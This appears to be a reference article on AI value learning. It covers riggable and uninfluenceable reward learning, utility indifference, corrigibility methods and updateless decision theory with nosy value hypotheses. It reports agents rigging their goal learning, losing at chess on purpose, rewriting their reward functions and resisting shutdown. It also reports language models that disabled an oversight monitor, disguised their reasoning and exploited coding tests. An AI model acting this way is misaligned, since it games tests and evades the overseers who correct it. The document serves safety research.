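Suppose the parents always agree, and BB and DD each have probability 1/2. Let η assign R_B to BB and R_D to DD. If the mother says "banker", the probability of BB rises to 1, so the formula gives R_B a probability of 1, as the child's rule does. The other three possible replies work the same way, so the process is uninfluenceable. Asking either parent is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 1 = 5.5.

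Now suppose that each of the four environments has probability 1/4. Asking either parent leads to R_B half the time and R_D half the time, for an average of ½R_B + ½R_D, so the process is unriggable. It is still influenceable. To prove this by contradiction, suppose that a suitable η exists, and let x be the probability that η gives to R_B in environment BD.

- If the mother says "banker", BB and BD become equally likely and the child's rule makes R_B certain. The average of the probabilities for R_B in these two environments must then be 1, so x = 1.
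- If the father says "doctor", BD and DD become equally likely and the rule makes R_D certain, so x = 0.

No η can satisfy both requirements. In BD, the child determines the right career by picking a parent, so there is no fact about it before that choice.

Finally, suppose the child is certain of BD. Asking the mother produces R_B, worth 10, and asking the father produces R_D, worth 1. The averages differ, so the process is riggable. The child already knows both answers, so it learns nothing by asking and picks the goal that is worth more.

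For an arbitrary prior, the gain from asking the mother instead of the father is (this reference's own calculation)

9 × [P(BD) − P(DB)]

The process is therefore unriggable only if the two ways the parents can disagree are exactly equally likely, and uninfluenceable only if the parents cannot disagree. A child who assigns 10% probability to BD and 5% to DB gains 0.45 by asking the mother. Unriggability seems fragile here, although a slight imbalance creates only a slight incentive.

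Riggable learning also makes the zero point of a utility function matter. Adding 20 to R_D in every history makes the child who is certain of BD prefer the father, because being a doctor then yields 21 and being a banker yields 10. Under either of the other two priors, the same addition raises the value of both options by 10, so the child's preference does not change.

### Losing at chess on purpose

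An agent can exploit an unriggable process too. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess. If a coin lands heads, the agent plays white and gets reward 1 if white wins. If it lands tails, the agent plays black with the opposite reward function. Before the toss, the agent can choose to swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each reward function has a probability of 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. But an agent that swaps will be rewarded for white not winning when it plays white, and for white winning when it plays black.

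Losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps. Suppose, ignoring draws, that it would win half its games if it tried to win and lose almost all of them if it tried to lose. The swap then raises its expected reward from 0.5 to nearly 1. The definition of unriggable doesn't rule this out because it covers only the average reward function, which stays the same when the agent changes which goal goes with which side.

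A theorem in the same paper partly closes the gap between the two properties. For every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, defined over a large enough set of environments, that has the same average reward function after every history and makes the same predictions about observations. An agent has the same optimal behaviour under both. For the child with four equally likely environments, one such η is:

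- in BB, 1.5R_B − 0.5R_D
- in DD, 1.5R_D − 0.5R_B
- in BD and in DB, 0.5R_B + 0.5R_D

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely, and the average of their reward functions is exactly R_B.

The theorem also applies to the chess game, so some uninfluenceable process leads the agent to lose on purpose too. In the child's case, the matching process assigns goals that nobody intended, such as a goal in BB that puts negative weight on success as a doctor. Making the goal depend on a fixed fact removes the agent's reason to tamper with the goal, but designers still have to choose the right fact and attach the right goals to it.

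Unriggable processes do have one definite advantage. Suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 under both reward functions, and the child is again certain of BD. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields only 1. Yet under either reward function alone, asking the father is better by 1. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, and they prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does it. They also prove that any riggable process can be made to produce such a sacrifice by relabelling its reward functions, that is, by replacing them with others while keeping the structure of the learning the same.

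### Learning what people would have said

Bostrom describes an agent that serves whatever values are written in a sealed envelope. Its goal is uninfluenceable because someone has already written the description. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent that must maximise whatever reward function an envelope *will* contain in an hour. This agent can write the reward function itself, so its learning is riggable. If it must instead maximise the reward function the envelope *would have* contained had nobody switched the agent on, writing its own gives it no evidence about what that function is, so its learning is uninfluenceable again.

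This works for any learning process ρ. The designer picks a default policy π, which the agent does not get to optimise, and defines

P(R | η_π, μ) = Σₕ P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ)

The goal in environment μ is the one the agent would have learned there by following the default policy. If the default is to ask the mother, what she would say determines the child's goal. The child can still ask the father, but his answer matters only as evidence of what hers would be.

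Armstrong and colleagues compared the two kinds of learner on a four-by-three grid. The father is one square west of the starting point and the mother two squares east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. Taking the money gives a reward of 10 under R_B, taking the stethoscope gives 1 under R_D, and every move loses 0.1 under both. A visit to either parent settles the goal. Until then, the standard agent gives each reward function a weight of one half. The counterfactual agent's default policy is to walk east to the mother, so her answer defines the correct goal. The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The experimenters ran each set-up 1,000 times.

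| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Its score by its own learned goal | Its score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
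| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent wastes four moves asking a question whose answer it already knows, because its rule makes R_B certain only after a visit. The second row is more worrying because the agent knows that either parent would say "doctor", yet half of its goal remains R_B as long as it asks neither. Going straight for the money then scores 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, while asking the father first would score only 0.7. In the third row, asking the father saves two moves, but half the time his answer differs from the mother's.

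Experiments this small mainly confirm what one can calculate by hand. The comparison also assumes the mother's answer is correct, which favours the counterfactual agent. Still, the experiments show that a standard learning algorithm finds these strategies without being programmed to avoid questions.

### Keeping expected values constant

Armstrong had described the same refusal to ask five years earlier, in *Motivated Value Selection*. In his "Cake or Death" problem, an agent gives equal weight to two goals, baking cakes and killing people, and can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can ask which goal is right, and it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it bakes one cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps its divided goals and causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it chooses not to ask.

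The agent's prediction about the answer ought to have changed its values already. Ordinary beliefs obey such a rule: a Bayesian who expects to be convinced of something tomorrow is convinced of it today. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it "conservation of expected ethics". If C(u) is the claim that utility function u is the correct one, then for every u and every action a

E[P(C(u) | a)] = P(C(u))

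An agent that satisfies this condition and foresees the answer "cake" must already value only cake, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

Armstrong then shows that the condition is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either three of the easier item or one of the harder item, and will learn whether cake or death is easier before it acts. It gives each goal a probability of one half, so it expects a utility of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 from making the easier item. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the right goal is the harder one, its expected utility would fall to 1, so it avoids the source. The condition still holds, because the expected probability of each goal stays at one half.

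His stronger version requires the equality to hold given any fact h:

E[P(C(u) | h, a)] = P(C(u) | h)

This condition also excludes the chess trick because, given that the coin will land heads, swapping the goals changes the probability that the agent wants white to win from 1 to 0. If h can be a full description of the environment, the condition is close to the later definition of uninfluenceable (our comparison). Armstrong was unsure how to build an agent that satisfies the condition and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

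### Compensating an agent for a change of values

His other proposal gives up probabilities over goals. The agent has a single current utility function u and replaces it with another, v, when an approved signal arrives. At that moment, constants enter its overall utility U so that the change neither benefits nor harms it:

before the change: U = u + C

after the change: U = v − E(v | u→v) + E(u | u→u) + C

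C is the sum of the constants from earlier changes. The notation u→v means the change goes through, and u→u means it fails. The signal passes through a random process with a very small chance of blocking it, so that "if the change had failed" has a definite meaning.

Suppose an agent that makes rainbows expects to score 100 if its goal never changes and 90 if its goal changes to making puppies (the numbers are this reference's own). At the change it loses 90 and gains 100, so its expected total stays at 100. If it could arrange beforehand to score 150 for puppies, the deduction would also be 150, so it has no reason to do so. It also doesn't care whether its next goal is puppies or kittens. Armstrong proves that the agent single-mindedly pursues its first goal until the change and its second afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change.

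The forum post *Proper value learning through indifference* explains the idea with a donor who gives £10 a day to one charity and considers another a tenth as effective. The donor should agree to switch charities if someone else gives £9 to the original one. Applied directly to an agent, this scheme would compensate it for what it loses as judged by its old values. The post points out that this fails if the new utility function is the old one minus 10. The agent would act exactly as before and so receive no compensation, but its utility would drop by 10, so it would resist a change that makes no practical difference. Deducting the expected value of the *new* function, as the formula above does, fixes this.

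A commenter objected that such an agent would let a saboteur or an accident change its values as readily as its programmers. The reply was that the agent receives the compensating constants only for changes made through an approved process, and would resist any others. The commenter also denied that this was value learning, since it "makes the AI hold still while values are force-fed to it". That criticism seems fair, because an indifferent child has no more reason to visit either parent than to avoid one. Armstrong suggests adding a separate drive to learn, which would disturb the agent's indifference by an amount that designers could at least estimate.

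Indifference has other drawbacks. Before its values change, the agent would sacrifice any number of future puppies for one more rainbow, and Armstrong accepts that the method requires this. The agent may also neglect the mechanism that updates its values, or build other agents that lack it. A variant called causal indifference evaluates the agent's plans as though someone had set the instruction from outside. According to *Human Control* (2023), this makes the agent prepare for every instruction it might receive and avoid building helpers that resist correction. It still gives the agent no incentive to keep people properly informed.

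Other work extends these methods. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) distinguishes three aims: making rewards depend on an event without giving the agent an incentive to manipulate its probability, making the agent act as if some event could never happen, and changing smoothly from one reward function to another. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) adds a compensating term that stops an agent in a toy world from lobbying people about when to press its shutdown button, though richer versions of that world need further safeguards.

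Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, takes a related approach that applies to almost any goal. The agent gets a free option to reject updates to its goal. Each action then earns the value that the agent predicts for it, under the original goal, if it takes the action and rejects updates. A small bonus δ goes to the agent if it in fact accepts them:

R_C(s, a, accept) = Q(s, a, reject) + δ

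R_C(s, a, reject) = Q(s, a, reject)

Here s is the current state and Q is the predicted value. The agent considers only the score of its present action, not those of later ones. As an illustration, suppose walking straight to a target is worth 10, taking a detour to disable the shutdown signal is worth 9, and δ is 0.1. Walking straight there and accepting updates scores 10.1, more than walking straight there and rejecting them (10) or taking the detour (at most 9.1). The bonus depends on accepting updates, whether or not one arrives, so the agent has no reason to provoke one. When Hudson instead gave large rewards for updates in a fruit-picking grid, agents often ignored ripe fruit beside them and went after the fruit that would trigger an update.

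Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. A monitor would shut a model down if its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When told that they could disable the monitor, the models did so 73.4% of the time. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it 1.0% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%. They still cheated on the tests about nine times in ten, because the method makes an agent accept correction but does not improve a bad goal. Hudson changed only the prompt, so the experiment shows that these models can follow a description of such a goal but does not test whether training would instil one.

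### What designers must settle beforehand

Armstrong and colleagues admit that uninfluenceable learning is hard to specify. If the goal is whatever a parent would say if asked, designers have to define "asking" and "parent" before the agent starts. A loose definition might count a leading question as asking, or a recording of the mother's voice as the mother. Designers also cannot leave these definitions to be fixed later, because a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. The paper suggests looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and change.

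One commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* made a similar argument for compensation. Defining people's true values as something the agent cannot affect would take a very advanced system. For an early system, it is much easier to point to an input field that the programmers control and then remove the agent's motive for interfering with it.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways of making learning uninfluenceable. It defines "uninfluenceable" in terms of the expected result of learning, a property Armstrong and colleagues call "unriggable". In the paper's grid world example, an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function for collecting rocks. Visiting the user corrects the function, and stepping on certain squares lets the agent rewrite it. A standard agent rewrites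 it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects everything. A *direct learner*, which treats the user's intention as a hidden fact and the user's input as evidence, goes to the user as soon as possible if it knows the user is trustworthy. A *counterfactual learner* works out that the user would have asked for diamonds and collects them.

Direct learning has the same difficulties as priors over goals, since the designer has to supply both the prior and the likelihood of the user's input, and an agent with the wrong likelihood may dismiss a valid correction. Counterfactual learning avoids this problem if the agent can learn how people come to give their instructions and the same process would operate under the default policy. But the agent may then ignore a valid correction that people would not have made under that policy. Suppose the garden robot uncovers a rare orchid and its owner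 tells it to stop mowing. If the robot's default policy was to stand idle, nobody would have found the orchid or given the order, so the robot may keep mowing.

Both kinds of learner still have an incentive to gather information, and Everitt and colleagues mention that this could lead an agent to forcefully interrogate its user. As a safeguard, they suggest that the agent plan as though its learning process will never change, so that it has no reason to stop people from replacing the process if it causes trouble.

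Uninfluenceable learning also needs a fact that does not change, and people's preferences may change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob objects at first and rates the first showing −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later showing +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each taken at the time of the showing, will convert him whenever there are more than two rounds.

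Fixing the goal as Bob's initial preferences removes that incentive, but if Bob believed in conspiracy theories from the start, the system will permanently show them to him, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's preferences should count. Each either permits influence that people would not want or is so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many settings. They also point out that the same numbers can describe an influence most people would welcome, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine which version of Bob the system should serve.

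## The view that an ordinary updateless agent can learn values

An updateless agent judges every policy by its initial probabilities, even if some fixed fact defines what people value. One might therefore expect it to work out which goal scores best under its prior and pursue that goal whatever people later tell it.

In a comment under his post *In defense of open minded UDT*, Abram Demski calls this view the naive position. If an agent is unsure whether people value puppies or rainbows for their own sake, and rainbows are easier to make, it will fill the universe with rainbows and ignore any evidence that people value puppies. Demski credits the forum writer cousin_it with a reply, and repeats it in a later post, *Geometric UDT* (2025).

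### Four policies for puppies and rainbows

Before building a superintelligent machine, people have narrowed human values down to puppies or rainbows, which they consider equally likely. In rainbow-world, filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 and filling it with puppies is worth 0. In puppy-world, puppies are worth 90, because they are harder to produce in bulk, and rainbows are worth 0. Within three seconds of being switched on, the machine can tell which world it is in by observing people. It has four possible policies.

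| Policy | Utility in rainbow-world | Utility in puppy-world | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 | 45 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The naive position rests on comparing only the first two rows. An updateless agent keeps its probabilities at one half each, but it can still choose a policy that prescribes different actions in the two worlds. The last policy is best, and a value learner would follow it too.

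The even odds are not essential. Demski's post on the foundations of decision theory, *Complete Class* (2018), which he published under the name abramdemski, calls one decision rule a Pareto improvement on another if it does at least as well in every possible world and better in at least one. By that standard, the last policy improves on each of the other three. It therefore has the highest expected utility under any prior that gives both worlds some probability. With a prior of only 1% for puppy-world, it is worth 99.9, and always making rainbows is worth 99. (Calculations in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

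### Why the two kinds of agent agree

Real evidence about values is rarely this clear. If the machine misreads people 10% of the time in either world, following its reading is worth 90 in rainbow-world and 81 in puppy-world. Always making rainbows is now better in rainbow-world, so neither policy is a Pareto improvement on the other and the choice depends on the prior. Following the reading is better if the prior probability of puppy-world is above 10/91, or about 11%.

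An updateful agent has the same threshold, and the reason is general. Let P(v) be the prior probability of value hypothesis v, P(x | v) the probability of observing x if v is true, and U_v(a) the utility of action a in a world where v is true. The expected utility of policy f is then

EU(f) = Σₓ [ Σ_v P(v) · P(x | v) · U_v(f(x)) ]

As with the urn, the agent can maximise each observation's bracket separately. By Bayes' rule, P(v) · P(x | v) equals P(x) · P(v | x), so the bracket for x is P(x) times the expected utility an updateful agent would calculate after observing x. An updateless agent therefore makes the same choice as an updateful one without calculating a posterior.

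This answers the earlier worry about a garden robot that becomes updateless before it finds the note. In the bracket for "leave it alone", mowing scores 0.07 and leaving the grass scores 0.27, so the robot still leaves the meadow unmowed. These scores are the same products that Bayes' rule gave before rescaling.

The two agents also agree when evidence accumulates. Suppose the agent that began with a 1% probability for puppies makes a series of observations, each with a probability of 0.9 if people want puppies and 0.1 if they want rainbows. After two such observations, the bracket gives a score of 0.01 × 0.9² × 90 ≈ 0.73 for puppies and 0.99 × 0.1² × 100 = 0.99 for rainbows. After three, the scores are about 0.66 and 0.10. The updateless agent therefore switches to puppies at the third observation, as the updateful agent did when its posterior for puppies reached 88%.

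Both agents also value information equally. Suppose the effort of telling the two worlds apart reduces utility by c. In the original example, looking and then acting on the result is worth 95 − c, and always making rainbows is worth 50, so either agent would look if c were below 45. The same reasoning covers longer sequences of questions and actions, as long as the utility in each world depends only on what the agent actually does there. The agent's plans for one sequence of answers then have no effect on the worlds where it receives a different sequence.

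An updateless agent that agrees with an updateful agent also shares that agent's faults. It cannot learn a goal with a prior of zero, and it is sensitive to the arbitrary scales of the utility functions. The argument shows only that, under certain assumptions, becoming updateless adds no further obstacle to learning.

### What the proof takes for granted

The formula assumes that when v is true and the agent observes x, the only part of the policy that affects the resulting utility is f(x), the action the agent takes after observing x. This assumption can fail in two ways.

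A utility function might take account of other worlds. For example, a puppy hypothesis might also count the puppies that the agent would have made if people had valued rainbows. Such a hypothesis is called *nosy*. The example above works because neither of its hypotheses is nosy.

The other possibility is that what happens in one world depends on what the agent would have done in another. In an example from *Geometric UDT*, a powerful being in puppy-world, Omega, simulates rainbow-world and creates or destroys puppies according to what happens there. Even if utility under the puppy hypothesis depends only on real puppies in puppy-world, the agent's choice in rainbow-world affects how many there are. Counterfactual mugging has the same structure. A broad prior is likely to include some such worlds, which is one reason for proposals to revise the prior itself.

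In both cases, U_v(f(x)) has to become U_v(f, x), which depends on the whole policy f, so the brackets can no longer be maximised one at a time. The standard framework in *Complete Class* does not allow for either case, because its loss function, L(θ, a), depends only on the state of the world θ and the action a that the agent takes in it. Demski also discusses the more general claim that UDT does at least as well as updateful theories and behaves updatefully whenever that is best. He says this is not strictly true as mathematics without further assumptions, including a definition of "optimal", though people convinced of UDT tend to be comfortable with those assumptions.

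A defender of UDT could accept both exceptions and deny that they are failures. *In defense of open minded UDT* presents an imaginary critic of Demski's position, who argues that UDT departs from the best action after a given observation only "when it has a good reason". On this view, if a different action would do more good in other worlds, by the agent's own prior and utility function, the agent is right to take it. This is a fair defence of the agent's consistency, but it is less reassuring to people in the world where the agent has sacrificed their interests, especially if the reason comes from a part of the prior that its designers never examined.

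Some cases only appear to be exceptions. In the comments on *Complete Class*, cousin_it imagines someone who learns from HAL, a computer, that cows have feelings, and who concludes that eating cows would still be wrong even if HAL had a glitch and reported that they had none. According to cousin_it, this reasoning is valid and needs no nosy preferences, because there are two possible worlds, one in which eating cows is acceptable and one in which it isn't, and HAL's report is fallible evidence about which is real.

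Suppose, for example, that the two worlds are equally likely and HAL is wrong 10% of the time. Eating a cow is worth 1 if cows have no feelings and −20 if they do, and not eating one is worth 0. In the bracket for the report "no feelings", eating scores 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 20 = −0.55, so both kinds of agent decline to eat the cow even after HAL says it would be fine. The worlds where HAL is wrong affect the decision because they produce the same report and so belong in the same bracket. A nosy preference, by contrast, concerns worlds in which eating cows really is acceptable. Such a preference seemed "irrational and not worth modeling" to cousin_it.

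### When the answer takes a long computation

The evidence may also come from calculation. An advanced system might have all the data it needs about people and still have to work out what it implies. Demski's argument in *In defense of open minded UDT* depends on a case like this. People have narrowed their own prior down to two candidates and cannot tell which better represents their beliefs, but a superintelligent AI could. One candidate is so bad that even a 50/50 mixture of the two would lead UDT to catastrophe by the other's standards. Demski concludes that the AI should be updateful about which candidate is correct.

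A commenter did not see why, and offered a counterexample with two envelopes. Opening one gains $100, and opening the other loses $10,000. Nobody knows which is which, but a long computation would settle it. The designers build an updateless agent that maximises money, with a prior that the $100 is in whichever envelope the computation identifies. If the agent has time, it runs the computation and opens the right envelope. If it has no time and can only open a random envelope or abstain, it abstains.

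Opening a random envelope has an expected value of 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10,000 = −$4,950, and abstaining is worth $0. Running the computation and following its result is worth $100. The agent can adopt this policy before it knows the result, because the policy specifies what to do in either case. Once the computation returns "left", the alternative in which it returns "right" turns out to be mathematically impossible. The updateless agent still gives that alternative half the weight, but this does no harm, because its choice after the result "left" has no effect in that alternative.

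The agent would also be suitably cautious about shortcuts. If a faster method identified the right envelope with probability q, the expected value of following it would be $100q − $10,000(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above about 99%. So, at least in this example, UDT can learn from a computation and still be careful about irreversible mistakes.

The example works because the designers describe the goal by pointing to a computation and because each possible answer concerns only its own case. The computation has the same role as the note in the garden. In reply, Demski accepts that ordinary UDT succeeds here but argues that a broad prior will also contain hypotheses under which the cases are not separate.

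### The result on value learning

Some evidence suggests that cousin_it had a more general argument in mind. In the thread under *Complete Class*, cousin_it described agents that have no probabilities, only a utility function over "combined outcomes", each of which specifies what happens in every possible world at once. Such an agent can therefore follow UDT without updating on anything. Demski asked whether the framework offered any insight into value learning, and described the problem of nosy hypotheses. In a later comment, cousin_it announced "a recent result about value learning in UDT" and said it worked very nicely and did not have that problem.

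The result is very probably the one in *UDT can learn anthropic probabilities*, a forum post linked in a comment in the same thread. The post is about anthropics, the study of how to reason about one's own existence as evidence. It compares two rules for weighing possible worlds when an agent may be copied. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), as the post uses it, a world's weight does not depend on how many copies of the agent it contains. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the weight is multiplied by the number of copies.

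The rules lead to different bets. Suppose an event has odds of 1 to N, and there will be N² copies of the agent if it happens but only one if it doesn't. The agent chooses between a bet that pays each copy a dollar if the event happens and one that pays each copy a dollar if it doesn't. If N is 10, the event leads to 100 copies. Under SSA, the odds stay at 10 to 1 against the event, so the agent bets against it. Under SIA, they become 100 to 10, or 10 to 1 in favour, so the agent bets on it.

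In a repeated version of the game, every copy keeps its memories and plays again for many rounds. The updateless agent values each copy's welfare by the average of that copy's SSA and SIA weights. Although this mixture is fixed, the bets vary with the copies' memories. A copy that remembers being copied in most rounds bets on copying, as SIA recommends, and a copy that remembers the opposite bets against it.

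The explanation is again that each decision affects only some of the outcomes. A copy that remembers five copyings in eight rounds knows that its bet will mostly affect descendants with a high weight under SIA and a low one under SSA. With N = 10, each copying multiplies the ratio of SIA weight to SSA weight by 10, and each round without copying divides it by 10. After five rounds with copying and three without, the ratio is 100 to 1. The agent still cares half according to SIA and half according to SSA, but at this point SIA determines the bet.

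This resembles value learning because SSA and SIA are here two ways of caring about one's copies. It also shows that the agent can behave like a learner even when there may be no fact to learn. Most copies end up following SSA if they are weighted by SSA, or SIA if they are weighted by SIA. The post concedes that an agnostic observer cannot say what the agent has learned. One commenter noted that if many people took part, most of the agents at the end would believe in SIA, but most descendants of most of the original people would believe in SSA.

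Another commenter was unsure whether the result was deep, and suspected that a suitable utility function could reproduce any process of "updating", including one that breaks the rules of probability. The commenter gave the example of ten coin flips in which tails creates copies of the agent. If the agent values its copies having money after heads, tails, heads, but values it much less after either possible fourth flip, it will bet like someone who does not update by Bayes' rule. The example seems sound. If a utility function can assign any weight to any history, an updateless agent is not guaranteed to treat evidence sensibly. The guarantee in the derivation above comes from the weights P(v) · P(x | v), which a designer has to supply.

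The announcement also claimed more than this result can support. Each rule in the copying game gives little weight to copies whose memories favour the other rule, so the two rules mostly don't compete over the same copies. Demski's problem was about value hypotheses that still give weight, perhaps just as much, to situations where the evidence favours a rival. The copying game extends the case for updateless learning to mixtures of values, but it does not include that problem.

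### Telling the agent to satisfy the pattern locally

A commenter on *Geometric UDT* suggested removing the problem by changing the instruction. Designers might tell an AI to use data it has not yet seen to model what people want, and to satisfy that model. If the AI understands this as "globally maximize the modeled pattern", it will maximise the average of all the models it might arrive at, which prevents it from learning. The commenter's simple fix is to have the AI maximise the pattern *locally*, so that it prefers its outputs to match the pattern it has observed, without requiring them to be right across all possible worlds.

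To make this precise, let M(x) be the utility function that the agent's modelling procedure derives from data x. A local agent maximises

Σₓ P(x) · M(x)(f(x))

Each model scores only what the agent does after the data that produced that model. This design keeps the brackets separate, and in the puppies example the agent again picks the policy worth 95.

How much the fix accomplishes depends on what M(x) scores. If it scores only the agent's output, neither exception can arise, because events in other worlds don't affect whether the output fits the data. But such an agent would also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and so lose the main benefit of being updateless. If M(x) instead scores everything that happens in the agent's own world, the agent keeps that benefit, but Omega can again make the number of puppies in one world depend on what the agent does in another.

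The word "observed" causes a separate problem when the agent can influence its data, because P(x) then depends on the policy and the learning is riggable again. The child who knows that the parents disagree would still ask the one who will say "banker". Being updateless does not help, because asking that parent is also the best policy from the start. Designers would still need to make the learning process uninfluenceable.

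Even then, a local agent would ignore any concern people have for what happens in other possible worlds. Demski thinks people's values may well include such concerns, in which case this simplification would work against them.

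## Value hypotheses that care about other possible worlds

An updateless agent learns values as well as an updateful one if each value hypothesis scores only what the agent does in worlds where that hypothesis is true. But a hypothesis can also score what happens in worlds where it is false. For example, people who value puppies might want puppies to exist even in a world where people value rainbows. *Geometric UDT* credits Diffractor (the forum name of Alex Appel) with discovering such hypotheses and naming them "nosy neighbors". It suggests "nice neighbors" for hypotheses that score only the worlds where they are true. One commenter thought "nice" was a bad name because these hypotheses would ignore even the torture of everyone in other worlds.

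Demski described the problem in a 2018 comment on his post *Complete Class*. His example is an agent unsure whether vegetarianism or meat-eating is right. A non-nosy vegetarian hypothesis counts only the meat eaten in the world where vegetarianism is right, while a nosy one also counts the meat eaten in the world where eating meat is fine.

### How one world can contain facts about another

Nosy hypotheses, which care about other possible worlds, seem to conflict with the single fact-checking utility function, because that function scores each world only by what is in it. In puppy-world, for example, it counts only the puppies in puppy-world.

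Demski resolves this by treating a world as a complete list of propositions, each marked true or false, as one can in logic. A puppy-loving utility function might check the proposition puppy(L) for every location L and count the true ones. But the list may also include propositions about what the machine would have done if people had valued rainbows, and the utility function can check those too. Demski calls such propositions "windows to other worlds".

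This doesn't require other possible worlds to be real, because a good stand-in is enough. Someone in puppy-world might think through in detail what would have happened in rainbow-world, or run a detailed simulation of it, and the result would be a fact about puppy-world. Mathematics may provide stand-ins even if nobody does either. If mathematical statements are true or false, some of them describe how events unfold in rainbow-world or a close approximation to it.

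Demski's example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. The outcome of a starting pattern is a mathematical fact, whether or not any computer runs it. A person has nosy values if they care what happens in the Game of Life in the abstract, rather than only about runs on actual screens, which are events in their own world. A puppy hypothesis that searches the Game of Life for puppy-like structures and adds them to its score also has nosy values.

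Most mathematical facts are beyond the agent's control, so they add the same amount to every policy's score and don't affect which policy the agent chooses. The exceptions are facts about computations that contain the agent. A mathematical description of rainbow-world includes the agent seeing evidence that people value rainbows, and what happens next depends on the agent's policy. How the agent would respond to that evidence can therefore change the score that a nosy puppy hypothesis gives to puppy-world.

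### Rainbows whatever the agent observes

Demski's second puppies-and-rainbows example keeps the even odds and the payoffs of 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies, and the machine can again tell within three seconds which world it is in. But both hypotheses are now nosy, and each gives equal weight to both worlds. As Demski explains in the comments, this means that if people value rainbows, they want them just as much in the counterfactual puppy-world as in the real rainbow-world. It does not mean that anyone values rainbows and puppies equally.

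| Policy | Utility if people value rainbows | Utility if people value puppies | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 0 | 90 + 90 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 100 + 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Make puppies in rainbow-world and rainbows in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Make rainbows in rainbow-world and puppies in puppy-world | 100 | 90 | 95 |

The updateless agent always fills the universe with rainbows, even in puppy-world, where it sees that people want puppies. Demski concludes that the naive concern about updateless value learning can be right, though one commenter thought rainbows were the correct choice under these assumptions.

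The last two rows have the same value, so this agent has no preference between giving people in both worlds what they want and giving them the opposite. It also has no use for evidence. In the first example, it would have given up as much as 45 units of utility to find out which world it was in. Here it would give up nothing. (Calculations in this section that name no source are this reference's own.)

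People who value rainbows get 100 from matching the action to the world but 200 from always making rainbows, so matching is no longer a Pareto improvement on every other policy. The choice now depends on the prior and on the scales of the two utility functions. If the puppy hypothesis used 110 instead of 90, the agent would make puppies everywhere, and an arbitrary choice of scale would determine what people in both worlds receive.

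An updateful agent with the same two hypotheses does make puppies in puppy-world, because by then it gives the puppy hypothesis a probability of 1. But before it looks, it expects 95 from acting this way and 100 from always making rainbows. If it can rewrite itself during those three seconds, it has a motive to commit to rainbows. An updateful design therefore avoids the problem only if the agent learns what people value before it can commit itself.

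### How nosy a hypothesis has to be

Demski's example gives the two worlds equal weight, but less nosiness can be enough. Let p be the prior probability that people value rainbows, a the payoff from rainbows and b the payoff from puppies. Let k be the weight that each hypothesis gives the other world, compared with 1 for its own. The first example has k = 0 and the second has k = 1. Each action then contributes the following to expected utility:

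in rainbow-world: rainbows p·a, puppies (1 − p)·k·b

in puppy-world: rainbows p·k·a, puppies (1 − p)·b

The agent makes rainbows in puppy-world when

p·k·a > (1 − p)·b

If this holds and k is at most 1, the agent also makes rainbows in rainbow-world, where the case for rainbows is at least as strong and the case for puppies is no stronger. So this inequality determines when always making rainbows is the best policy. At even odds, with payoffs of 100 and 90, it requires k to exceed 0.9.

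This condition is much easier to meet when the true hypothesis starts with a low prior, which matters because few people care about merely possible worlds nearly as much as their own. If puppies start at 1%, the threshold for k falls to 0.9/99, or about 0.009. The rainbow hypothesis then wins in puppy-world even if it cares about that world only a hundredth as much as its own.

Better evidence does not help, because the calculation already assumes that the agent knows for certain which world it is in. With weaker evidence the agent does no better. Suppose the agent's observations are L times as likely in puppy-world as in rainbow-world. For a non-nosy pair of hypotheses, they multiply the odds in favour of puppies by L, just as Bayes' rule requires. For a nosy pair, the agent acts as though they had multiplied the odds by only

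(L + k) / (1 + kL)

If k is above 0 and at most 1, this factor never exceeds 1/k, however large L becomes. The table shows the factor for observations that are each nine times as likely if people want puppies, as in the earlier examples.

| Weight on the other world (k) | One observation | Two | Three | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 81 | 729 | None |
| 0.01 | 8.3 | 44.8 | 87.9 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10 |
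| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
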